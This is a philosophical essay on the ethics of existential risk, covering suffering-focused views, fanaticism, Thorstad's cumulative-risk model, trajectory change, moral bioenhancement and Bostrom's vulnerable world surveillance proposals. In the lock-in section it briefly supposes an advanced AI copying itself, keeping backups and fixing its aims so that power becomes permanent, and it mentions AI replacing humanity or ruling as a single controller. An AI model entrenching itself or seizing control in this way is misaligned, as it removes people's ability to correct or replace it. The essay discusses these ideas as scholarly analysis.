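An obvious objection is that pain lies on a continuum from mild to terrible. Enough happiness could surely outweigh an hour of pain from a hangnail, but if that pain is made slightly worse again and again, it eventually becomes torture. At some step, a tiny increase must produce a pain that no happiness could outweigh. Crisp replies that we can know a man without hair is bald without knowing exactly where baldness begins. This is a fair answer to anyone who demands the exact point, but it doesn't explain why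 so small a difference in pain should make an unlimited difference in value.

Suppose instead that the 3,600 seconds of torture are spread one at a time across a very long and happy life. Hardly anyone would choose death to avoid them. Crisp answers that people may be failing to add up the seconds, and that dread takes time to develop, so isolated seconds lack part of what makes torture so bad. He also points out that most people who judge these cases have never been tortured, and that those who have suffered badly may not be able to recall what it was like. The writer Harriet Martineau, who had a painful tumour, found that she could remember having each attack but not how it felt.

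A milder priority for suffering is easier to accept and changes the value of preventing existential catastrophe much less. Suppose a future contains 100 units of happiness and 10 of suffering. If suffering counts three times as much as happiness, the future is worth 100 − 30 = 70, still well worth saving. The total turns negative only if suffering counts more than ten times as much.

Someone who accepts Crisp's hour can still care about existential risk, because a permanent tyranny full of misery is also an existential catastrophe. But she would not count keeping a happy future possible as a benefit. She also has no reason to welcome a nuclear war, which would cause immense suffering and probably leave survivors to endure more.

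### Very small chances of very large gains

Bostrom's calculation also relies on expected value being a good guide when the probabilities are almost zero. In the St Petersburg game, an old puzzle about this, a casino tosses a coin until it lands heads, and pays £2 if that happens on the first toss, £4 on the second, £8 on the third and so on. Each possible result adds £1 to the expected payout (½ × 2, ¼ × 4, ⅛ × 8), so the expected payout is infinite, yet no sensible person would sell their house to play.

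Philosophers call it "fanaticism" to let tiny probabilities of enormous gains decide everything. The same reasoning extends beyond finite gains such as 10⁵² lives. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* observes that the chance of bringing about infinite value isn't zero, so for a fanatic it outweighs every finite consideration. The post uses this to defend work on existential risk, but a critic could equally use it to reject fanaticism. Anyone can claim to offer an infinite reward, and a fanatic would have to rank even a tiny chance of it above Bostrom's 10³⁰ lives.

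It is also hard to see how anyone could know in practice that an action reduces risk by 10⁻²⁰ rather than increasing it by the same amount. Bostrom writes that if we saved a billion lives, the indirect effect on existential risk, for better or worse, would almost certainly matter more than the lives themselves. He means to show how important existential risk is, but if we don't know whether the effect would raise or lower the risk, we can't use his calculation to determine whether saving a billion people is good.

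It can also be unclear whether much larger efforts would raise or lower the risk. A reader's comment on the newsletter version of *Against Maxipok* complains that the rule assumes we know how to reduce existential risk. The reader can't tell whether it is safer to slow AI development or to continue it and solve the safety problems before someone less careful builds AI.

Fanaticism is a serious objection to Bostrom's most extreme example but a weak one to spending public money on safer laboratories, because the case for most work on existential risk doesn't depend on probabilities like 10⁻²⁰. If the chance of extinction this century is 1 per cent and the world's governments could reduce it by a tenth, to 0.9 per cent, they would save eight million of today's lives in expectation, without counting anybody in the future. Each researcher or donor contributes only a small part of this, as each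 voter does in an election.

### Surviving one century after another

In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad accepts expected value and totalism for the sake of argument. He shows that even then, people who think existential risk is very high have less reason to reduce it than they suppose.

Suppose each century is worth v if humanity survives it, and each carries the same risk r of extinction. The chance of surviving one century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving two is (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is

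V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

If the risk of existential catastrophe is 20 per cent a century, the future has the same expected value as four centuries, compared with 999 centuries if the risk is 0.1 per cent.

Now suppose we reduce this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leave later risks as they are. The chance of surviving this century rises by fr. If we survive, we gain this century, worth v, and the future beyond it, worth v(1 − r)/r. Together these are worth v/r. So

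gain = fr × v/r = fv

The risk r cancels out because when r is high, there is more risk to remove but less future to save. Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life, whether the risk falls from 20 to 10 per cent or from 2 to 1 per cent. Even removing all of it is worth just one century.

We can put Bostrom's conservative numbers into this model. If a billion people live for about a hundred years each, v is a billion lives. At 20 per cent risk, surviving this century is worth five billion lives. Reducing the risk by one in a hundred million is therefore worth 50 lives, whereas Bostrom calculated a hundred million lives for the same reduction.

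The two results differ because Bostrom's calculation counts the whole billion years as gained if we avoid catastrophe, whereas in this model we have to avoid it again every century. In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad quotes Bostrom's calculation at the start of a series on inflated estimates and first discusses cumulative risk. A billion years is ten million centuries. For humanity to have even a one in a hundred million chance of lasting that long, the risk would have to average below about two in a million per century. Anyone who puts this century's risk at one in six needs to explain why they expect it to fall so far.

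The model is very simple, and Thorstad changes it in several ways. Later centuries may be worth more than this one, because more people are alive or their lives are better. The table shows the value of reducing this century's risk by a tenth.

| How the value of a century grows | Risk of 20% a century | Risk of 2% | Risk of 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| In proportion to time | 0.5v | 5v | 50v |
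| With the square of time | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v |
| With the cube of time | 60.5v | 73,505v | about 75 million v |

Cubic growth is roughly what would happen if settlers spread through space in every direction at a steady speed. Thorstad doubts this will happen, since demographers expect the population to shrink and the expansion would have to start soon to help. But the table also shows that growth can make risk reduction astronomically valuable if the risk is already low. In each case with growth, the more dangerous we think the world is, the less we gain by making this century safer.

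We could perhaps reduce the risk in every century by a fraction f, which would gain f/(1 − f) × v/r. If the risk is 20 per cent per century, permanently cutting it by a tenth is worth five-ninths of a century, and permanently cutting it by nine-tenths is worth 45 centuries. Neither value is astronomical, although a permanent cut of nine-tenths would be an extraordinary achievement.

### Whether the danger will pass

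The best reply is that the present danger won't last. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought that civilisations may go through a "time of perils", when they have the power to destroy themselves but haven't yet learned to control it. If humanity gets through, it might be safe for a very long time.

Suppose the dangerous period lasts N centuries, including this one, and the risk then falls to a much lower level s. A safe future is worth v(1 − s)/s, and reducing this century's risk by a fraction f gains

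fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + fr(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × v(1 − s)/s

The first part is the gain during the dangerous period and is never more than fv. The second part is the extra chance of reaching safety multiplied by the value of safety, and it can be very large. In this table, a 20 per cent risk is again reduced by a tenth.

| Risk per century afterwards | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
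| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

(In one sentence Thorstad gives the figure of 160 centuries for a later risk of 0.1 per cent, but his formula and his own table give 16.)

He compares two people who each have a 20 per cent chance of dying every day. One faces this danger for only a weekend, so it makes sense for them to do almost anything to survive. The other faces it for a year and is so unlikely to survive that it makes more sense to enjoy the time that's left.

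Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser. Thorstad finds this short on detail and tests it with the example of unity. India and China each contain more than 15 per cent of the world's people, so a world government would represent less than seven times as many people as either government does now. It would represent only twenty times as many people as the government of a country with 5 per cent, so it should care at most twenty times as much about human survival. That would help, but the risk has to fall by a factor of thousands. But his argument assumes that governments care in proportion to population, and it leaves out the main advantage of unity, which is that no country could rely on others to pay for reducing the risk.

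Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that as people get richer, additional consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety. Under certain conditions, risk in his model rises for a while and then falls towards zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for a time of perils, but he objects that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, while the people most worried about extinction blame technology. He adds that safety technology can be dangerous too. For example, a machine that can push asteroids away from the Earth can also push them towards it. The model also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, which hardly anyone who works on existential risk believes.

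Other writers hope that settling space will make humanity safer. Living on a second planet would help against asteroids, which are very unlikely to hit both planets in quick succession, but natural dangers are only a small part of the risk. People who could release a virus on Earth might also be able to send it to Mars. Settlements around distant stars would have years of warning, but Thorstad thinks they will take many millennia to build. He sets aside a further suggestion, that advanced AI could end the dangerous period by putting civilisation under a single controller, because it raises too many questions for one paper.

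His objections show that we shouldn't take a time of perils for granted, but the argument may not need much confidence in one. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the danger will last two centuries and then fall to one in ten million a century. If it does, reducing this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 160,000 centuries, so a 1 per cent chance of that is worth 1,600. *Contra Thorstad* argues similarly that if there is only a 1 per cent chance that people will try to create as large a population as possible, the expected value falls by a factor of just a hundred.

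In *Epistemics*, Thorstad calls this move "the nontrivial probability gambit" and argues that the claims it relies on aren't very plausible. He is right that we shouldn't give a claim a 1 per cent probability just because nobody has refuted it. But the two-century scenario adds at least as much as the 0.1v we get without it unless its probability is below about one in 1.6 million, and it is hard to see how anyone could be that sure about the next few hundred years. The gambit therefore restores much of the value, but makes that value depend on a scenario we may think very unlikely.

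### Saving the world and making it worse

Maxipok also assumes that avoiding existential catastrophe is what matters most about the long-term future. In January 2026, in *Beyond Existential Risk*, published by the research organisation Forethought, William MacAskill and Guive Assadi argued that other changes could matter as much. They divide the value of an action x into two parts:

ΔEV = (Pₓ − P_b)K_b + Pₓ(Kₓ − K_b)

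Here P is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, K is the expected value of the future if we do avoid it, and b stands for a baseline in which we waste our time or money. If a catastrophe has zero value, the action is worth PₓKₓ and the baseline is worth P_bK_b, and the formula divides the difference between them into two parts. The first, existential impact, is the gain from making catastrophe less likely. The second, trajectory impact, is the gain from making a surviving civilisation better.

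We can apply this to the paper's strong world government, which removes a 1 per cent risk of extinction from bioterrorism but makes the future 5 per cent worse. Without the government, P_b = 0.99 and K_b = 1. With it, Pₓ = 1 and Kₓ = 0.95. So

ΔEV = (1 − 0.99) × 1 + 1 × (0.95 − 1) = 0.01 − 0.05 = −0.04

Maxipok recommends the government because only the +0.01 counts under that rule. If the risk were 5 per cent, the two options would be equally good, and if it were higher, the government would be better despite its faults. The example shows that we can't judge world government by existential risk alone, not that it is a bad idea.

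A commenter on *Against Maxipok* objects that a rule of thumb can't be true or false, and that it should be judged by how often it gives good advice compared with other rules, not by a single failure. MacAskill and Assadi test a stronger claim, that in the most important decisions any action close to the best overall is also close to the best at reducing existential risk. Another commenter points out that maxipok is easier to agree on, because the United States, China and Russia might all promise not to end the world but would find it much harder to agree on which values should shape it.

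### Very good or nearly worthless

Maxipok would still be good advice if nearly all possible futures were either very good or nearly worthless, a claim MacAskill and Assadi call Dichotomy. If Dichotomy is true, no surviving civilisation is much better than another, so trajectory impact is always small and the world-government case can't arise. Bostrom himself once said that existential risk is a less useful concept if futures vary continuously from bad to good.

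One defence is that civilisations that are good enough will keep improving until they are close to the best possible. MacAskill and Assadi compare this to a planet's gravity, which captures any object that comes near enough. There is some reason to expect such improvement. A person who has a billion times more than she needs gains little from more luxury, so even a weak wish to do good might decide how she spends the rest.

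But she may want something else without limit, such as a longer life or the largest stamp collection in the galaxy. She may also be sincerely wrong about what is good, and build endless temples. An immortal dictator who held all power could learn what is right and not care, or avoid ever hearing the arguments. The commenter on *Against Maxipok* who discusses this replies that people who want to do whatever is right, and who share their evidence, should come to agree. Perhaps they would, but the dictator doesn't meet those conditions.

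A second defence is that value has an upper limit, and most surviving civilisations would come close to it. If a hundred billion people were living wonderfully happy and free lives on an Earth where nature had recovered, hardly anybody would accept a 99.9 per cent chance of painless extinction for a 0.1 per cent chance of something even better. A limit on value would also deal with the St Petersburg game, because the prizes would stop growing in value.

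MacAskill and Assadi answer that this limit would make today's decisions depend on how well life went in ancient Egypt or is going on distant planets, since that determines how close the universe already is to the limit. They also doubt that there is a limit on how bad things can get, since a hell with ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad. There are roughly 10²² star systems within reach, so if a single happy planet is near the upper limit, a universe full of torment could be more than 10²² times as bad as that planet is good. Even a minuscule chance of such a universe would then make human survival bad in expectation, so the upper limit would not support maxipok.

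One reader doubts that so many people would live in misery if they could end their own lives. The reader may be right about most societies, but a regime that wanted its victims to suffer would hardly let them end their lives.

The third defence is that the best uses of resources are vastly better than all the likely alternatives. If one kind of experience produced a thousand times more value per unit of energy than anything else, a future without it would be nearly worthless by comparison. Some people report extraordinarily intense experiences. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and in one survey more than half of the respondents called their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense.

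But sensations such as brightness and loudness grow much more slowly than their physical causes, and there are signs that pleasure does too. Most people would presumably refuse to trade ten years as good as the best moments of their lives for a 0.1 per cent chance of ten years of the best possible experience, and otherwise ten years of nothing much. This suggests that they don't think the best possible experience is a thousand times better. MacAskill and Assadi remain undecided, because there was no evolutionary pressure for humans to be capable of the greatest possible happiness.

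They also have a reply that works even if the best uses are vastly better. Different groups may end up with different parts of space. If those who want the best uses control 30 per cent of the resources, the future is worth about 30 per cent of the maximum, and their share could just as easily be 10 or 60 per cent. A commenter suggests that with an enormous number of groups, the differences would average out and all such futures would be worth about the same. That is true only if the groups develop independently, and a rule made before anyone leaves the Earth could affect them all in the same direction.

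We could also be unsure whether Dichotomy is true. MacAskill and Assadi think this uncertainty counts against it, because combining a view that allows only two kinds of future with one that allows a range gives a range. The exception would be if far more were at stake when Dichotomy is true, but they reply that favouring a theory because it implies higher stakes leads back to fanaticism.

### How long a change can last

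One could also defend maxipok by arguing that only existential catastrophes have permanent effects, because wars, dictatorships and changes in morality all fade eventually. MacAskill and Assadi point out that this would support a narrower rule, because if every tyranny falls in the end, only the end of civilisation is permanent. We should then aim only to keep some civilisation of human origin going, and even an AI that replaced us would meet that aim.

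They also think the premise is wrong. They consider lock-in, where some values, institutions or distribution of power become effectively permanent, at least as likely this century as extinction. Human rulers die and their successors change their minds, but an advanced AI told to enforce a constitution could copy itself exactly, keep backups in many places and check that its aims hadn't changed. Distance might also cause lock-in in space. If a star system is much easier to defend than to conquer, whoever settles it first may keep it for good.

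A temporary hold on power could become permanent in stages. A dictator who lasts ten years might use that time to secure another twenty, and by then have the technology to stay forever. A commenter on the forum summary is less sure that even an AI would keep its aims fixed, because it would go on learning about the world, and new evidence can change what its basic concepts mean. "Effectively permanent" is therefore a guess about machines that nobody has built, and no survival record or fossil evidence supports the judgement that lock-in is as likely as extinction.

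If lasting changes are possible, they can be worth more in Thorstad's model than reducing this century's risk. At a risk of 20 per cent a century, the future is worth 4v, so making every future century 5 per cent better is worth 0.2v. At a risk of 0.1 per cent, the same improvement is worth about 50v. Reducing this century's risk by a tenth is worth 0.1v at either level of risk. High risk makes both kinds of work less valuable than Bostrom's numbers suggest, but a permanent improvement adds value in every century that humanity survives, while making one century safer helps only once. A permanent reduction in risk is a fairer comparison. At 20 per cent, lowering the risk by 5 per cent of its level in every century is worth about 0.26v, slightly more than the permanent improvement.

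## Proposed remedies and their cost to freedom

To reduce existential risk, Persson and Savulescu mainly want to change people's motives, while Bostrom mainly wants to change what people can do, by influencing which technologies arrive first and giving states far greater powers to stop dangerous acts. Either remedy could take away much of people's freedom.

### Why education might be too slow

Persson and Savulescu value moral education but doubt that it is enough. Education can teach people what is right, but they often know that already and still don't do it. To behave well, a person has to want to do right strongly enough to overcome selfishness, favouritism towards relatives and hostility to outsiders. Persson and Savulescu suggest that this may be why people have improved so little morally since the time of Confucius, Buddha and Socrates, compared with how far technology has advanced.

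Harris, in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, thinks that traditional methods such as education, public disapproval and the law have greatly reduced racism over a hundred years and could eventually defeat it. Persson and Savulescu suspect that anti-racism is often a façade that gives way when resources run short, and they cite the violence in the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda in the 1990s.

Persson and Savulescu quote an estimate that supports Harris's position. Steven Pinker calculated that if the wars of the twentieth century had killed the same share of people as the wars of a typical tribal society, two billion people would have died instead of 100 million. This twentyfold improvement happened without drugs. Persson and Savulescu answer that a single outbreak of violence could now wipe out all life. Their objection is therefore mostly that education, which may well make people better, works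 too slowly to keep up with improvements in weapons.

They don't expect liberal democracy to make up the difference either, because voters are biased towards the near future. Andersson (2014), in *Moral Enhancement Won’t Work For The Very Reason It Is Claimed To Be Desirable*, lists liberal democracies among the dangers described in *Unfit for the Future*. He thinks the moral weaknesses that make enhancement desirable could also keep it from working. For example, a voter who won't pay more for petrol to help strangers in 2100 has little reason to vote for a drug that would make her care about them.

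MacAskill is more hopeful about persuasion. He observes that communities often settle their values early and keep them for a very long time, as Christians did with their attitude to infanticide. If concern for the distant future became similarly fixed worldwide, humanity's prospects would be much better. In their 2024 reply, Persson and Savulescu agree that values can lock in but doubt that concern for the distant future will while human nature stays as it is. MacAskill admits that it's hard to be moved by an abstract ideal about people we will never meet, and that he took a long time to accept it himself. Persson and Savulescu see no reason to expect more of people who are less morally motivated and less well informed than he is.

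The history of slavery is some evidence against the view that moral progress requires biomedical help. Slavery had wide support in the eighteenth century, and most societies later turned against it without such help. But unlike people who haven't been born, enslaved people could rebel, escape and tell others about their suffering.

Locking in our values would also be dangerous, because we might choose the wrong ones. MacAskill would therefore lock in tolerance, so that people could keep correcting their mistakes. Persson and Savulescu reply that a tolerant society leaves room for intolerant groups, which might win power and lock in much worse values.

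They also think MacAskill is too quick to infer a good future from the fact that the best futures are more likely than the worst. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best future is worth 100 and has a 5 per cent chance, the worst is worth −100 and has a 1 per cent chance, a fairly bad one is worth −20 and has a 60 per cent chance, and a fairly good one is worth 20 and has a 34 per cent chance. The expected value is 5 − 1 − 12 + 6.8 = −1.2, which is slightly bad even though the best future is five times as likely as the worst.

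### What a moral drug would have to do

Persson and Savulescu want to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice. By altruism they mean the ability to imagine vividly what it is like to be someone else, together with a wish for that person to feel good rather than suffer. A sense of justice keeps anger in proportion to the offence and directs it only at people who deserve it.

They think both dispositions have a biological basis, which would mean that drugs or genetic methods could change them. They report that identical twins are strikingly similar in both. They also cite the psychologist Simon Baron-Cohen's claim that women generally have more empathy than men, and suggest making men more like women, or at least more like the men who already resemble women in empathy and aggression. This evidence is weaker than they suppose. Differences between men and women can come partly from upbringing,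 and there may be no drug that can safely change even a strongly inherited trait.

In 2008 they thought such treatment was possible "only to a very small extent", and in 2011 they wrote that it might well take too long to arrive.

*Towards a systematic evaluation of moral bioenhancement* (Kudlek, 2022) lists research findings that the hormone oxytocin promotes trust, sympathy and generosity. Changing people's levels of serotonin or testosterone can reduce aggression and make them more fair-minded, more cooperative and more reluctant to harm others. Brain stimulation has reduced impulsiveness in psychopaths and improved self-control.

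To prevent ultimate harm as Persson and Savulescu propose, these effects would have to last for years, extend to strangers and future generations, and occur in somebody who wants to kill millions of people. Making a volunteer more generous for an afternoon is little evidence that any of this is possible.

Persson and Savulescu's clearest example of an existing treatment that prevents serious harm is hormonal castration, which reduces paedophiles' sex drive and so the risk that they will abuse children. They say no form of cognitive enhancement works as well. They count it as a drawback that the treatment also deprives the men of sexual enjoyment. The treatment weakens a desire without making the men more altruistic or just, so it shows that drugs can prevent some crimes but doesn't show that they can improve character.

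### Compulsory, like fluoride

In 2008 Persson and Savulescu wanted any safe and effective moral enhancement to be compulsory. *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement* quotes their comparison with "education or fluoride in the water" and their reason, that the people who most need the treatment are the least likely to want it.

The Serbian philosopher Vojin Rakić objected that compulsory enhancement would take away something essential to being human. In 2013 Persson and Savulescu replied that nobody has unlimited free will, and that some restrictions we never chose are good for us, such as our disgust at eating faeces. Rakić answered in 2017 that a person either has free will or lacks it, so compulsion would remove it altogether.

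According to *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement*, Persson and Savulescu have moved away from compulsion in their more recent work. Rakić and Ćirković agree that the two no longer recommend it but complain that they haven't opposed it either. The 2024 article proposes enhancement "by whatever available means that are safe and effective" and doesn't specify whether anyone may refuse. Their original argument for compulsion is as strong or weak as before, so if they no longer support it, they need to explain how a voluntary scheme would reach the people they fear.

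The comparison with fluoride is also imperfect, because fluoride still protects a town's teeth if a few families drink bottled water, whereas one person might cause a scheme to prevent ultimate harm to fail.

### The freedom to do wrong

Harris's best-known objection draws on *Paradise Lost*, in which Milton's God says that he made man "Sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris thinks freedom lies in the gap between knowing what is good and doing it. If a treatment closed that gap, people would behave well because they had to, and he sees no virtue in that.

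Persson and Savulescu reply with a dilemma. If people can be free even when earlier causes fully determine what they do, a drug doesn't make them less free, since it only changes what they are determined to do. If people are free only because nothing fully determines what they do, no drug can be completely effective, because their freedom limits its power. They add that a very good person may find it psychologically impossible to torture a child, and that nobody thinks she is less free than someone who finds it easy.

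The example is more convincing than the dilemma. Even if every choice has a cause, some causes seem to threaten freedom more than others. Persuading a man to give up his revenge is different from secretly drugging him. If freedom requires that nothing determines our choices, a strong enough drug might destroy it. But a woman who knows she has a violent temper and asks for treatment seems to be using her freedom, so Harris's objection is much stronger against compulsory enhancement than against enhancement in general.

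Harris also worries that a drug to weaken aversions would be imprecise. He says racial prejudice, unlike a fear of spiders, usually involves false beliefs, which evidence can correct. Some strong aversions also belong to any decent morality. We ought to feel one towards somebody who tortures the people we love, and a drug that weakened aversions in general would weaken this one too. Harris says he would welcome a treatment that affected only bad aversions, but he doubts that anyone will ever make one.

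### Stronger in the wrong places

In *Moral bioenhancement is dangerous*, Nicholas Agar (2015) thinks imprecise treatments would usually do harm. He accepts that a treatment could in principle give everyone the outlook of a committed environmentalist such as Rachel Carson, but he doubts that any pill will directly produce better moral judgements. He expects attempts to improve moral motivation to strengthen some parts of moral thinking out of proportion to others. For example, a drug that doubled a judge's sympathy but left her sense of fairness unchanged might make her feel so sorry for a weeping defendant that she forgot the absent victim.

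Kudlek describes one possible answer, from Brian Earp and colleagues. They would improve a person's ability to recognise when empathy is appropriate, and to feel or suppress it accordingly, instead of just giving her more of it. This would meet Agar's objection, but it would require far more advanced technology, because making someone more sympathetic is a crude change compared with altering her brain so that she can tell when sympathy is out of place.

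Torres thinks stronger moral motives would reduce the threat from some malicious people, but warns in *Moral bioenhancement and agential risks* that they could make others more dangerous. A blackmailer with a virus might back down if he cared more about his victims, but someone who thinks the planet would be better off without humans might become more determined.

Torres concludes that moral bioenhancement should be either compulsory or unavailable to the public. A free choice could give the worst results if zealots were keen to strengthen their sense of duty and blackmailers declined. Compulsion would reach the blackmailers, but it would also strengthen the sense of duty of every zealot who hadn't thought of taking the drug.

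Fenton points out that moral enhancement itself depends on scientific progress. She also disputes how Persson and Savulescu weigh the risks of that progress. They compare scientific progress to a lottery with a 1 per cent chance of losing everything and a 2 per cent chance of a small prize, because life is already good and science can make it only slightly better. Fenton replies that this is true only for the lucky, and that people who live with disease, disability or failed harvests could gain enormously. She adds that refusing to enhance people's intelligence is also dangerous, since cleverer scientists might be the only ones able to stop climate change in time.

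Her reply seriously weakens the lottery comparison. It does less to settle what we should do, because the same clever scientists could also make better weapons. That depends on which discoveries come first, a question on which Bostrom is more helpful than either side.

### The urn of inventions

Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones bring both benefits and harms, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has drawn many balls but no black one so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

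He asks what would have happened if nuclear weapons had been easy to make. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which only a large industrial effort can produce. If anybody could have set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass, Szilard might have persuaded the American government to close every physics department. But out-of-work students would have wondered what the secret was, and some would eventually have guessed it. Governments couldn't have removed all the glass and metal either.

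The vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns, and there is no reliable way to solve global problems when countries' vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary so widely that a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

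Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. Losing 15 per cent of today's eight billion people, or 1.2 billion, would be the worst disaster in history, but humanity could recover from it, so the vulnerable world hypothesis covers far more than existential catastrophe. Bostrom thinks it's an open question whether the hypothesis is true, and that nobody could reasonably be confident that it's false.

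He distinguishes four ways in which a black ball could do its damage.

| Bostrom's example | What goes wrong | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Easy nuclear weapons | Mass destruction is so easy that a few malicious people are enough | Stopping individuals before they act |
| A safe first strike | A few powerful states gain by attacking first | A world authority that can enforce disarmament |
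| Much worse global warming | Billions of people each gain a little from a slightly harmful act | Rules that every country has to enforce |
| An experiment that turns the Earth into strange matter | Careful people go ahead and are unlucky | More caution, if nobody less careful follows them |

Bostrom concedes that his urn metaphor makes invention look more random than it is. He suggests imagining balls with different textures, which give some clue to their colour before anyone pulls them out.

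### Developing the protection first

If we can guess something about technologies in advance, we may be able to change the order in which they arrive. Bostrom's principle of differential technological development, which he first stated in 2002, is to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against existential risks from nature or from other technologies.

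The principle can be useful even if people will eventually invent everything that can be invented. Suppose scientists will develop both an easy way to make a deadly virus and a cheap sensor that detects it in the air. If the virus comes in 2040 and the sensor in 2050, the world has ten years without protection, which could be avoided by reversing the order.

Some applications seem obvious to Bostrom. Scientists shouldn't work on enriching uranium with lasers, because slightly cheaper nuclear power isn't worth making bombs easier to build. They should work on spotting disease outbreaks and detecting secret weapons programmes. A few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so nobody else would need to own a machine for it. These measures take away very little freedom, and mostly from people in a few specialised jobs.

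But a rule against dangerous research might not have stopped the researchers who made the lethal mousepox virus, because they were looking for a contraceptive. The principle also fails when attack is permanently easier than defence, because then a delay only postpones the danger. Bostrom rejects the alternative of stopping technology altogether, since he counts that as permanent stagnation.

### What better motives could achieve

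Bostrom also considers changing people's motives, but expects this to help little where one malicious person can do the damage. He estimates that halving the number of people who would destroy civilisation might reduce this kind of risk by only 5 or 10 per cent.

Suppose a thousand people would each carry out one attack, and nobody knows how many attacks it takes to devastate civilisation. Bostrom thinks we should treat each order of magnitude as roughly equally likely, so the number needed is as likely to lie between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100 or between 100 and 1,000. Halving the attackers to 500 helps only if the number needed lies between 500 and 1,000. On a logarithmic scale that is a small part of the range:

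log 2 / log 1,000 ≈ 0.30 / 3 = 10%

With a million attackers it would be 0.30 / 6, or 5 per cent. (The thousand and the million are chosen here for illustration.)

Better motives would also do little about harms that everyone contributes to. Bostrom imagines an act that saves each person who does it some fraction of their income, but devastates civilisation if half the world does it. He suspects that a saving of less than 1 per cent would tempt half of us. If people became altruistic enough that it took 2 per cent, the change would protect us only if the saving was between 1 and 2 per cent. This may be too gloomy, since more altruistic people might also vote for a law against the act, and a law can work even when many who obey it are selfish.

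Motives matter most when few people hold the power to cause a catastrophe. Bostrom remarks that a safe first strike would be much less alarming if the rival states felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. Similarly, when only the staff of a few laboratories can use a dangerous new technique, screening them could gain several years.

This suggests a smaller version of Persson and Savulescu's proposal, in which heads of government and certain biologists would accept moral enhancement as a condition of the job. It would restrict the freedom of very few people, all of whom could choose other work. But the wicked might exploit the good, a worry Kudlek reports about enhancement in general. For example, a president too gentle to retaliate might invite an attack.

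### If one refuser is enough

A voluntary scheme for the whole population is much less effective against lone attackers. Suppose 100 people in the world want to release a deadly virus and each has a 1 per cent chance of succeeding in any given year. The figures in the table are invented and based on the assumption that the attackers act independently.

| Scheme | Attackers left | Chance of a release within a year |
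|---|---|---|
| No enhancement | 100 | 63% |
| Voluntary, and a fifth of the attackers accept | 80 | 55% |
| Voluntary, and the good example of others also halves the remaining attackers | 40 | 33% |
| Compulsory, and the drug works on nine attackers in ten | 10 | 10% |

Compulsion works far better here, but the chance of a release over ten years is still 63 per cent, the same as in a single year without any scheme.

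The third row draws on *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement*, which argues that behaviour spreads much as diseases do. Researchers have found that people who experience rudeness pass it on to others who never met the first rude person. If enough people are vaccinated against a disease, even the unvaccinated can be protected, because the disease runs out of people to infect. In the simplest model, if each case would lead to three more without protection, the disease dies out once just over two-thirds of the population is protected. The paper suggests that voluntary moral enhancement could have a similar threshold, though nobody knows where it would be.

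The comparison works well for violence that people copy from each other but badly for ultimate harm, because herd immunity prevents epidemics but not first cases. Unlike a single case of measles, a single person with the right virus might cause a catastrophe. According to the paper, small groups could still cause ultimate harm, and stopping them would be left to the police and counter-terrorism services. The paper also expresses uncertainty about why enough people would volunteer. Rakić had suggested that moral people are happier, but the paper describes this as less than convincing after the public's doubts about Covid vaccines.

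Supporters of a compulsory scheme rarely discuss the practical problem of enforcing it. The state would have to find everyone, including people in hiding, and check that they had taken the drug. A state that could do this could probably also find a secret laboratory, so it would need the drug much less.

### Watching everyone

Bostrom thinks that if one person can cause devastation, only extremely effective preventive policing will be enough. In the system he describes, everyone would wear a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that record all the time. Software would analyse the recordings and pass anything suspicious to an officer, who could ask the wearer what they are doing or send a drone. The system would blur intimate body parts, and other people and programs would watch the officers. Bostrom calculates that it would cost $140 a person each year, less than 1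 per cent of world output, and it might pay for itself by preventing ordinary crime.

Tags wouldn't stop a government from starting a war, so he also argues for much stronger global governance. A world authority could order every state to dismantle its nuclear weapons and could send inspectors to check. It could also compel states to monitor their citizens, since a country that refused on grounds of privacy might shelter someone who goes on to kill billions. He writes that, for the purposes of the hypothesis, a single dominant superpower would do as well as a world institution.

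Bostrom doubts that waiting for a black ball to appear would leave enough time to respond. A blogger might explain how to kill people with a scientific result a week after a journal publishes it, whereas a reliable surveillance system would take many years to build. Visible danger also does not always produce agreement. People knew during the Cold War that nuclear weapons might kill them, but the superpowers achieved only limited disarmament after decades of effort.

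Bostrom says he is giving one reason for these powers, not an overall verdict. He accepts that they could help a despot crush a rebellion, make everybody bland and cautious, and leave no country free to try something better. He suggests building the system in advance, keeping it on standby, and requiring several independent bodies to agree before anyone can use it. If a responsible government built such a system in calm times, it might prevent a worse government from building one in a panic. But the safeguards would have to restrain whoever held power later, and those people would have the most reason to remove them.

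### Between extinction and tyranny

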